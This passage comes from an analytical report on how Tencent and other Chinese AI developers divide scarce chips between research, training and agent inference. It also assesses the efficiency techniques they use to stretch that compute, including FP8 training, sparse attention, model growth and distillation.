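How much of this a company short of chips could give up depends partly on how many failed final runs the trials prevent. If a final run fails with probability q and the developer repeats it until it works, the developer needs 1/(1 − q) runs on average. Trials that cut the chance of failure from 50% to 10% reduce that average from 2 runs to 1.1, saving at most 0.9 of a final run. But the three developers spent 3.4 to 9.4 times as much on everything else as on final runs. For preventing failed runs alone to justify even the lower figure, a final run without trials would have to fail more than three times in four.

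Most of the money probably goes to improving methods and data. A company can cut that spending without putting its next model at risk, but its methods will improve more slowly later.

Cutting the derisking runs is risky, especially when the final run is long. Tencent's last two previews were 18 weeks apart. If a 30-day run failed at the end, that gap would leave time for another attempt or two, but a 100-day run would leave no time for another. The larger an untested run is relative to the stock, the more it puts the whole generation at risk.

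A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because others have already done them. It can read papers, train on answers from stronger models, or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found mixed evidence. The American developer Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, and MiniMax does have the highest share of spending on final runs. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share is similar to OpenAI's. Nobody has shown that a developer can put, say, half of its research computing into final runs and still produce good models.

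### Users compete for the same chips

Research uses only part of the stock. The table compares research with inference, using Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and three other companies.

| Company | Period | Research and training computing | Inference computing | Research share of the two | Final runs' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 7% |
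| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | not estimated |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 18% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12% |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies the research share by Denain and Wu's percentages, which cover slightly different periods. OpenAI's inference figure also leaves out what Microsoft presumably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

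Inference takes more of the stock as a developer gains users. By 2025 OpenAI's computing was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research still gained chips because OpenAI's total stock grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Half of the new stock was about three times as much as research's earlier 74% share of the old one. On a fixed stock, the same shift would have taken away a third of the research chips and made every research job take about 50% longer.

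Tencent doesn't publish how much of its computing stock goes to training new models. If a quarter of its estimated 94,000 H100-equivalents went to research, and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs would get 2.5% of the year's chip time, or 1.8×10^25 FLOP at 25% utilisation. That is enough to pre-train three models of Hy4's size on 20 trillion tokens each. If half of the stock went to research and 23% of that to final runs, it would be enough for 14. At today's model sizes, then, other uses of the chips probably strain Tencent's supply more than the final runs do.

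### Why agents use so many chips

Inference takes a third as much computing per token as training, so after a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, serving users has taken as much computing as pre-training did. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches that point at 60 trillion. This took a while when people mostly asked chatbots short questions, but Hy4 flash, Tencent's small November model, passed 50 trillion tokens on its first day.

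Most of the increase comes from agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, writing code and checking the result. At each step the model typically receives the whole history of the task again. If each step adds m tokens, the model reads m·k(k + 1)/2 tokens over k steps, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. After fifty steps of 2,000 tokens each, the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens.

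WorkBuddy, the office-work agent Tencent launched in March 2026, had more than 10 million daily users by early November, and they used over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). That is roughly 10 million tokens per user per day, or about four tasks like the one above.

The token counts in press releases are a poor guide to chip use, because servers can store the intermediate results for text they have already read, and WorkBuddy also offers other companies' models. If Tencent computed every one of those tokens afresh on a model of Hy4's size, one day of WorkBuddy would take 9.8×10^24 FLOP. That is more than Hy4's assumed pre-training, and about five times what 94,000 H100-equivalents can do in a day at 25% utilisation. In the fifty-step example, only 4% of the tokens are new. At that rate, WorkBuddy would need about a fifth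 of the stock if it ran entirely on Hy4, and more in practice, because inference usually achieves lower utilisation than training. Even when most of the computation is reused, one popular agent can take more chip time than all of a company's final runs.

In October 2026 Dowson Tong, who heads Tencent's cloud business, said that the spread of agents in coding and office work was making demand for computing grow much faster than supply. HK01's *騰訊季績前夕 湯道生率先曝AI最新部署 算力緊張至2026下半年* reports that he named WorkBuddy, the Yuanbao chatbot and WeChat's Xiaowei assistant as the main users of computing within Tencent. Outside the company, carmakers and makers of humanoid robots were renting chips to train their own models.

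Forecasters expect the shortage to last, although there is some reason to doubt their numbers. 经济参考报's *智能体发展重塑算力需求格局* (2026) cites a report by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, which predicts that suppliers will be able to meet 71% of worldwide demand for AI computing in 2027, down from 79% in 2024. Inspur has an interest in predicting a shortage because it sells the equipment that would fill the gap. IDC also expects token use to grow by 4,823% a year from 2026 to 2030, which would multiply it nearly six million times.

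### Tencent's order of priority

Tencent has publicly ranked the uses of its chips several times, and the ranking has changed. In May 2025 Lau put applications with immediate returns first, naming advertising and content recommendation, and training large language models second. Advertising came first because AI had helped raise the share of viewers who click from about 1% towards 3% on some of Tencent's advertising space (*TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). While supply was short, management gave lower priority to renting chips to cloud customers.

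By November 2025, that policy was visibly slowing the growth of Tencent's cloud revenue. Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model* that Lau told analysts the company had enough chips for its own needs, but that its cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage. Capital spending that quarter fell 24% from a year earlier, to 13 billion yuan, but Tencent made 63 billion yuan in profit in the quarter, so it evidently had the money to buy more chips.

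In August 2026 James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that capital spending would go first to training larger and better Hunyuan models over the next few months, and then to inference for Hunyuan and the other models behind WorkBuddy (黄, 2026, *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局*). This does not quite reverse the 2025 order, because Lau was dividing up chips that Tencent already owned, whereas Mitchell was talking about new purchases, and Tencent counts spending on its established businesses separately.

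CIW's *Tencent's AI bet hardens at RMB10.5B Q2 cost* (2026) gives a longer ranking from the same call: Hunyuan training, WorkBuddy inference, AI in WeChat, and outside cloud customers. The last two places may be CIW's own interpretation. In its written results, Tencent says it is spending for much the same purposes, but doesn't rank them.

Three months later, Tencent was giving cloud customers more computing power. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026) quotes Pony Ma, the chief executive, as saying that Tencent had "allocated more compute to Model as a Service and GPU rental". Model as a Service customers pay to use a model that Tencent runs, while GPU rental customers rent the chips directly. Rental revenue rose more than 30% from a year earlier.

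### When a popular model delays the next one

When Tencent put Hy4 into WorkBuddy in November, many users hit their usage limits on the first day, and Tencent expanded capacity tenfold, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). If the stock of chips is fixed and those for such an expansion come from research, the next model's experiments and training take longer. Management will find it hard to return the chips to research, since paying customers notice an outage at once, while a postponed experiment goes unnoticed outside the company.

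Tencent hasn't reported a delay of this kind. In November 2026 it said it expected a longer wait before the next Hunyuan, and it blamed the new US rules, not demand for Hy4.

Cheaper models save fewer chips than you'd expect from their prices, because people use them more. IT168 reports that a task on Hy4 flash costs a thirteenth of what it costs on Hy4 preview. But within WorkBuddy, Hy4 flash received ten times as many calls on its first day as Hy4 preview did on its first day. If cost per task tracks chip time and tasks grew in line with calls, Hy4 flash needed 77% as many chips as the preview, so heavier use offset most of the saving.

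Revenue from a popular model can also speed up its successor by paying for more chips. This only works if an hour of inference on a chip brings in more than its full cost and a supplier is willing to sell the company more chips. In Epoch AI's figures, no developer came close to funding its research from the revenue left after inference costs. Anthropic had $1.8 billion left in 2025 but spent $4.1 billion on research computing. OpenAI covered a somewhat smaller share of its research computing in 2024, and MiniMax and Z.ai each covered about a tenth in 2025. Investors paid for most of the rest.

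Tencent pays for its AI work with income from games and advertising. Revenue from WorkBuddy, one of its AI products, reached an annual rate of more than $500 million in November, or about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Tencent's new AI products together lowered its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter. Lau said nobody knows when they will make money, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026).

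Renting chips out would bring in money sooner. In August Lau said that Tencent could resell computing power it had ordered a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%, but that it preferred to use this capacity for its own models and applications and rent out the rest (郑, 2026, *二季度资本开支翻倍增长，马化腾称要构建“全新的腾讯”*). The profit would not buy Tencent 30% more chips, though. If the markup came from a rise in prices since the order, replacements would cost more too. Extra revenue also doesn't help where export rules block a purchase.

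### Chips that can do only one of the jobs

Training and inference compete most for the best chips. An H800 can do either, but many other chips are practical only for inference.

Training and inference differ mostly in how many chips have to work together. Twenty chips can hold a copy of Hy4, and a second copy can serve other users without exchanging data with the first. A training run needs thousands of chips that combine their corrections after every batch, so slow links or slow arithmetic delay the whole group. A training run would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H100. The H20's memory bandwidth matters more at inference, because the chips must read the active parameters from memory again to produce each token.

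Lau made the same distinction in May 2025, saying that training needed higher-end chips, while inference for smaller models could sometimes use less powerful ones, including ASICs, which are built for a narrow range of tasks. Buyers who ignore this distinction can end up with unwanted chips. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026) summarises a Communist Party newspaper's criticism that computing centres backed by local governments bought low- and mid-range chips unsuited to large models, while high-end computing remains scarce.

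This also helps explain Tencent's change of policy on rental. Mitchell said in November that WorkBuddy and the models Tencent hosts for customers can run on Chinese-made chips, which the US rules don't restrict. To the extent that they do, serving more customers doesn't reduce the computing power available for training.

Post-training falls between the two, because reinforcement learning resembles inference. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 5% utilisation, an H800 runs at only a third of an H20's peak speed. A company with many H20s could therefore use them to generate many of the answers needed in post-training and save its H800s for pre-training.

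## Which techniques get more out of the same chips?

A company short of chips can also change how it uses them. In the formula for the number of generations, better software raises the utilisation u, and arithmetic with fewer bits raises the peak speed p. New model designs cut the arithmetic per token. Better data and training methods raise a, because a model learns more from the same arithmetic. More efficient inference leaves a larger share s of the chips for training.

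### Keeping the chips busy

DeepSeek-V3 is still the best-documented example on the H800. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of these chips, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens, and would have taken about 11 days on 10,000 H800s. Teaching the model to handle longer passages took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek put the total cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding all earlier research and trial runs.

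Most of the engineering went into moving data. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to other chips and back in every layer. This took about as long as the arithmetic and would have left the chips idle around half the time. To avoid that, DeepSeek worked on two batches at once, computing on one while the other's tokens were in transit. This required a second copy of the parameters in memory, and 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled traffic instead of arithmetic. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, because the links between servers carried less than a third as much data as those inside them.

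Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), refines the same idea by dividing the experts into small groups and starting on each group as soon as its tokens arrive. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without it, but DeepSeek gives no such figure for pre-training. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 9.7×10^24 FLOP by 6ND, about three times V3's total. If it needed as many chip-hours per FLOP as V3, its pre-training would take 7.9 million H800-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 chips.

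DeepSeek also calculated that, for the larger V4 model, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can carry the traffic for 6.1×10^12 FLOP per second of expert arithmetic without slowing it. An H800 with a 50-gigabyte-per-second link to other servers can run about 3.1×10^14 FLOP per second before traffic slows it, even if every token has to leave its server. That is 31% of the chip's 16-bit peak, close to what a well-run H800 sustains in practice. The H20's 16-bit peak is only about half of that 3.1×10^14 FLOP per second, so a similar link wouldn't slow it down.

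Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that overlapping communication with arithmetic sometimes slowed the arithmetic by more than the communication time it saved. Their group, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried several overlap schemes and dropped two.

Most developers have more room for improvement than DeepSeek did. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 235,000 chip-hours of pre-training on A100s at 21% utilisation. Utilisation fell to 14% for long passages and 8% in a further training stage. Software alone can make a large difference when the starting point is poor. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel sped up mixture-of-experts training by up to 1.71 times with custom code for the experts and a better division of the bookkeeping between chips (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*,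 2026).

A model's shape also affects how much useful computation a cluster can do. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), one configuration got about 1.2 times as much as another from the same hardware because its layers and experts suited the cluster better. If each generation needs four times as much computing as the last, that gain is equivalent to about an eighth of a generation.

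### Arithmetic with fewer bits

An H800 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the shorter numbers take half the memory and half the link capacity. However, they increase rounding error. A group of 8-bit numbers shares a scale, so one very large value can push the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek limited this error by using small groups, some with only 128 values. It also moved running sums into a more precise format at short intervals, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

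In practice, the gain from 8-bit arithmetic can be far below the theoretical doubling. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with V3's dimensions on 256 chips from the H800's family. Each chip processed 1,157 tokens per second with 8-bit arithmetic, only 3% more than the 1,122 it processed with 16-bit arithmetic. On a smaller model of 236 billion parameters, 8-bit training was 6% slower than 16-bit training with the same settings, probably because converting between formats takes time.

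Memory was the tighter limit in these tests. Training normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. If they don't fit, the program discards them and calculates them again. Tao and colleagues found that doing this throughout a model cut peak memory use by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth.

Zhang and colleagues got round this by storing many of the intermediate results in 4 bits, although their chips can't do 4-bit arithmetic. The memory they saved let them skip most of the recalculation, and throughput rose to 1,302 tokens per second, 12.5% above the best 8-bit result. On the 236-billion-parameter model, though, their fastest 4-bit setting was 6% slower than the fastest 16-bit one. The method is useful when a model barely fits in memory. In a smaller test, it raised the training loss by 0.61%, compared with 0.29% for ordinary 8-bit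 training.

In 2024, DeepSeek had already used only 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which works out at 1,543 tokens per chip per second. That is 19% more than the best result Zhang and colleagues got with a model of the same dimensions, so the quality of the rest of the software evidently matters more than the last few bits.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can do arithmetic in 4 bits, with a peak speed four times as high as in 16 bits. In *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small model, training ran only about 20% faster than in 16 bits, because only some of the matrix multiplications used the 4-bit format and everything else took as long as before. Large models seem to lose little accuracy with 4-bit training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an Nvidia model, reports an average difference in loss of less than 0.4% when copies of the model were switched to 16-bit arithmetic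 at three points during training. But the H800 and H20 don't support 4-bit arithmetic.

### Fewer operations per token

Hunyuan models use two techniques to reduce the arithmetic per token. One splits the network into more, smaller experts, so that a smaller share of it works on each token. The other compares each token with fewer of the earlier tokens.

| Model | Specialised experts per layer | Chosen for each token | How tokens draw on earlier text |
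|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 16 | 1 | full attention in every block |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 32 | 2 | full attention in 7 of 128 layers, Mamba2 in 57 |
| Hy3 preview | 192 | 8 | full attention in every block |
| Hy4 preview | 256 | 8 | attention to at most 2,048 selected tokens |

Small experts allow more specialisation for the same amount of computation and give a model many more ways to combine what its experts have learned. For each token in each layer, Hunyuan-Large has 16 possible choices of expert, TurboS has 496 possible pairs, and Hy4 has about 410 trillion possible sets of eight.

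The savings in chip time are smaller than the active parameter count suggests. The chips still have to store, exchange corrections for and update every expert, however few of them a token uses. When Tao and colleagues added experts in early tests but kept the active size fixed, throughput fell even though the useful work per token hardly changed. Their redesigned software reduced this slowdown. On Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, it reached 8.58×10^14 FLOP per second with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, about 3.5 times what an H800 delivers at 25% utilisation.

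Sparse attention reduces the number of full comparisons between tokens. With full attention, that number roughly quadruples when a passage doubles in length. Hy4 gives every earlier token a quick, approximate score, then runs the full comparison on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. Some layers reuse another layer's selection instead of scoring the tokens again.

Sparse attention saves more on longer passages. Over a million tokens, it removes 99.6% of the full comparisons. Over 4,096 tokens, it removes only a quarter, because half of the tokens have fewer than 2,048 others before them, and the quick scoring uses up part of that saving. Tencent used passages of 4,096 tokens for the main pre-training of TurboS and, according to *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), of its smaller A13B model. If it did the same for Hy4, sparse attention saved little in the part of training that used the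 most computing power. The saving comes later, when the model learns to handle long passages and when agents use it.

*HyScale* (2026) reports an improved method for that later stage, tested by training GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model with sparse attention, on 512 H20s. Quadrupling the passage length to a million tokens, with the same number of tokens per step, made each step only 27% longer. Utilisation rose from 20.9% to 27.8%. H20s can therefore do this stage reasonably efficiently, but 512 of them have only the peak computing speed of about 77 H100s.

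### What Hy3's scores can and cannot prove

Tencent compared Hy3's base model with three rivals (GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2) on 20 benchmarks. This comparison is the best public evidence on how well Tencent's sparser designs work.

| Base model | Active / total parameters (billions) | SimpleQA (facts) | SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Tests on which Hy3 scored higher |
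|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | 21 / 295 | 26.5 | 51.6 | 34.9 | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 / 355 | 29.3 | 49.6 | 27.4 | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 / 671 | 26.2 | 46.2 | 29.3 | 16 of 20 |
| Kimi-K2 | 32 / 1,043 | 34.4 | 51.1 | 30.9 | 8 of 20 |

Hy3 did best in mathematics, where it beat all three rivals on every test. Kimi-K2 had a clear lead in recalling facts, and it has 3.5 times as many total parameters as Hy3 in which to store them. But size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 is more than twice as large as Hy3 and scored no better on SimpleQA.

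The scores show that Hy3 reaches this level with fewer active parameters, so it needs less arithmetic for each token it serves. They don't show that Hy3 took less computing to train, which can't be determined without its token count. If it was trained on 26 trillion tokens, which is no longer unusual, its pre-training compute would have matched DeepSeek-V3's by the 6ND estimate.

DeepSeek's smaller V4 model is a better test of training efficiency because its active parameter count (13 billion) and training token count (32 trillion) are both public. The 6ND estimate, six times active parameters times tokens, puts its training compute at 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about three-quarters of V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, the smaller V4's base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks.

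### Learning more from each run

Before a big run, a developer has to decide how to divide the computing between a larger model and more tokens. Tencent used small experiments for this, which it describes in *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). Its engineers trained a series of models with between 10 million and 1 billion active parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, a very small model can't absorb the data and a very large one sees too little of it, so the loss traces a U-shaped curve as the size changes. The engineers found the bottom of each curve and fitted two formulas through the results:

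N = 0.0059 × C^0.5305 and D = 3.2 × C^0.50

N is the best number of active parameters, D is the best number of tokens, and C is the training compute. For the roughly 3.1×10^24 FLOP Tencent planned to use, the formulas gave 58.1 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens.

Tencent chose 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens instead. The loss curve is almost flat near its minimum, so a slightly smaller model performs nearly as well, and it uses 10% less arithmetic per token for as long as it is in service. The extra tokens raised the training compute by 12%. The flat curve also gives some protection against errors in the fit, which was extrapolated to a run using roughly 3,600 times as much compute as the largest trial.

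Developers have since moved much further from the optimum. Hunyuan-A13B used 20 trillion tokens for 13 billion active parameters. For the same compute, Tencent's formulas, which were derived from a different model design, would suggest a model about four times as large. Training a small model for longer than is optimal takes more compute to reach a given capability, but the developer recovers the extra compute during inference because a smaller model takes less to run. That can be worthwhile for a company with many users and few spare chips.

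Hunyuan-Large's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, averages 3.13 characters per token, compared with 2.78 for Llama 3.1's. It therefore splits the same text into 11% fewer tokens, which takes about 11% less computing to process.

Other improvements make each token more useful. Nearly 1.5 trillion of Hunyuan-Large's 7 trillion tokens were synthetic. Tencent's models wrote questions based on web pages, code and books, made the questions harder, and answered them. Another model then removed weak answers, and the team compared several answers to the same question to catch errors. Generating synthetic text also takes computing power. If a model of Hunyuan-Large's size had written all of it, that would have taken 1.6×10^23 FLOP, or 4.5% of the training compute, not counting the rejected answers.

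Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by training it on answers from its R1 series. This is one reason V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, which excludes the computing used to train the teacher. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. A single student model then generated its own answers, and the training software compared its predictions with the specialists' at every token. This gives the student far more feedback from the same text than ordinary reinforcement learning, which often gives only one score for a whole answer.

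Distillation works best when someone has already trained a good teacher model. Companies behind the frontier can save a lot of computing power this way, but a company at the frontier has to train its own teachers first.

### Growing an old model into a new one

A new generation of models normally starts from random parameters and makes no use of the computing that went into the last one. In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2026), Wang, Ding and colleagues instead tested enlarging a trained mixture-of-experts model and continuing to train it.

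They enlarged models in two ways. To make a model deeper, they copied each layer and placed the copy directly after the original. This worked better than stacking a second copy of the whole network on top, probably because layers near the input and output of a trained network differ systematically, and stacking puts an early layer right after a late one. To make a model wider, they copied its experts to double their number, and also doubled the number chosen for each token. They added a little random noise to the new experts because exact copies tend to stay identical during training.

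The largest experiment started with a 17-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. Doubling its layers produced a 35-billion-parameter model, which was trained on another 300 billion tokens. Doubling the number of experts then produced a 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 100 billion more. It averaged 64.2% across several tests, compared with 58.6% for the original model. A model trained from scratch with the same additional compute scored 6.2 points lower than the 70-billion-parameter model.

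That comparison favors growth, because only the grown model benefited from the compute already used to train the 17-billion-parameter model. In tests with a smaller model where total compute was equal, growth did about as well as training from scratch or slightly better. It did worse when the original model had used most of the compute before it grew. Growth therefore saves roughly the compute the developer has already used on the original model, and only if the later training is also substantial.

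If a company wants four times as much effective compute in each generation, the old model can supply at most a quarter of what the next one needs, so the next training run can shrink by up to a quarter. Later runs can shrink by the same fraction, but the total gain stays at about a fifth of a generation.

There are two reasons to doubt that a flagship would save even that much. First, the largest experiment was far smaller than a flagship's training run. Its first training stage used 7×10^21 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute in Hunyuan-Large's run. Second, growing a new model from an old one ties the developer to the old design. For instance, Tencent can't have made Hy4 from Hy3 by this method, because Hy4 has two fewer layers and represents each token with 6,144 numbers instead of 4,096. A better design may easily be worth more than a 25% saving. Tao and colleagues rejected a related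 shortcut, turning a trained dense model into a mixture of experts, because an earlier study had found that its early advantage faded over a longer run.

### More post-training on an existing base

Developers can also keep the same base model and train it further on tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

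Most of this work is inference, so each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can work on its own, outside a single large cluster. Each group sends back small amounts of text and scores, and occasionally receives the updated parameters. For Hy4, a full set at 16 bits is about 1.5 terabytes, which takes two minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Pre-training chips have to exchange a similar amount at every step, but groups writing answers can work for much longer between updates. A company with chips in several cities can therefore use many of them for this, although the chips that update the parameters still need fast links to each other.

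The disadvantage is low utilisation, because the chips spend so much time rereading the active parameters for every token. An H800 can read about 1.7 trillion 16-bit parameters per second, but it does only two operations with each one when working on a single answer. It therefore runs at about 0.3% of its peak, and needs around 300 simultaneous answers to be fully used. A mixture of experts needs many more, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In Hy4, each expert processes one in 32 on average, so a copy of the model would have to work on more than 9,000 answers at once. As the short answers finish, too few remain to use the chips well, which is why DeepSeek's finer overlap helped most here, with speed-ups of up to 1.96 times. An H20 needs fewer simultaneous answers, because its memory is fast relative to its arithmetic.

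OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much a developer can gain from post-training despite this waste. It came out in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and very likely took less compute to train than that model did. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes this to reasoning methods, which had made post-training the better use of compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

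The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, varies from test to test, and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because the new methods needed many experiments. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the data and the computing for experiments. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

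Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take about as much compute as tripling pre-training did. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

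OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but it doesn't publish training compute, so the forecast remains unconfirmed. The known facts fit the forecast. In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training a new model at Abilene, Texas, one of the sites that Epoch AI had expected to supply the extra computing. A larger site makes a larger training run possible, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI did one.

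Tencent's Hy3 had fewer active parameters than its predecessors, and Tencent credits the model's gains in coding and agent tasks to rebuilt reinforcement learning and more training tasks. For Hy4, Tencent also enlarged pre-training again.

### Cheaper inference

On chips that answer users' questions, the model's parameters and the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text read so far, both take up a lot of memory. With full attention, the cache grows with every token. Hunyuan-Large cut the cache by 95% by sharing one set of results among every ten attention heads (the parts that make comparisons in parallel) and between each pair of neighbouring layers.

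Long conversations can still fill a chip's memory. At 16 bits, Hy3's published dimensions give a cache of 328 kilobytes per token, so one conversation of the maximum 256,000 tokens needs 86 gigabytes, more than an H800 can hold. Hy4 stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers per token in each layer, which takes about a quarter of the space, plus a little for the quick scoring. DeepSeek has gone further. With a million tokens of context, its larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 did. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes another round of compression, intended to make agents cheaper to run.

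Hy4 also has a small extra layer that predicts the next few tokens, which the full model then checks in one pass. If most of the predictions are right, the chips produce several tokens for one reading of the full model's parameters. Tencent offers a version of Hy4 with 8-bit parameters, which fits on ten 80-gigabyte chips instead of twenty. Generating fewer tokens also saves computing power. *Hunyuan-TurboS* reports that the model matches leading reasoning models in a popular ranking with about half as many tokens, because it skips the long reasoning on easy questions. Its Mamba2 layers also made it 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor.

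If inference takes half of a company's chips and research takes the rest, halving the computing needed per query frees a quarter of the company's chips and raises research's share from 50% to 75%. This assumes that the freed chips are suitable for training and that users don't use the model more when it becomes cheaper, though they tend to.

### Which savings multiply

Savings in different terms of the calculation multiply. A model that needs half the arithmetic per token, on chips that run 1.4 times as fast, trains 2.8 times as fast. The next table converts several one-off savings into model generations, assuming each new generation needs four times as much effective compute as the last.

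| One-off saving | Factor | Generations added, no efficiency gains | Generations added if efficiency doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 25% to 35% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Each model grows out of the last | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Inference costs halve, from half of the stock | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning methods replace most of pre-training | about 10 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The first three rows together give a factor of 2.8, or about three-quarters of a generation without efficiency gains. The gain in the last row is much larger, but it uses Epoch AI's rough estimate, and most leading developers, including Tencent, have already made much of that saving.

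Many techniques overlap, so multiplying their published gains overstates the total. Storing results in 4 bits and hiding communication both raise utilisation, and a developer that already hides its communication gains less from shrinking it. Mamba2 layers and sparse attention remove the same comparisons between tokens. Synthetic data and distillation both take information from an existing model. Some savings also conflict. Sparser models tend to lower utilisation, and small models trained for a very long time use less compute for inference but more for training.

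Raising utilisation from 25% to 100% would only quadruple the computing power obtained from the same chips, which is enough for one generation without efficiency gains, and nobody gets close to 100%. Lower precision is also limited, because the H800 doesn't support arithmetic below 8 bits. Better designs, data and training methods have no such obvious limit, and because they raise *a*, they also reduce the growth in every later run.

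## How fast do efficiency gains arrive, and do they need computing power themselves?

If methods improve quickly enough, a company can train better models for years without adding a chip. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor r each year and the company wants g times as much effective compute in each generation. Its training runs can then stay the same size if it waits

ln g / ln r

years between generations. For the fourfold steps in the earlier examples, the wait is about 15 months if r is 3 and seven months if r is 10. If r is only 1.57, the wait is three years. Researchers have published estimates close to all three values. In the 18 weeks between Tencent's last two previews, even r = 10 gives only a factor of 2.2.

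### How researchers measure efficiency

A high score can come from good methods or from a lot of computing power. Researchers separate the two by fixing a level of capability and measuring how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. If one model reaches an exam score with 10^24 FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 2.5×10^23 FLOP, efficiency has risen fourfold.

The historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a standard formula for the loss L:

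L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for more each year, and fitted the two rates to the data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates together give the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes roughly this range.

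The method treats all developers at a given date as equally good, which they aren't. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, acknowledges this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and cites a critique according to which true growth could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

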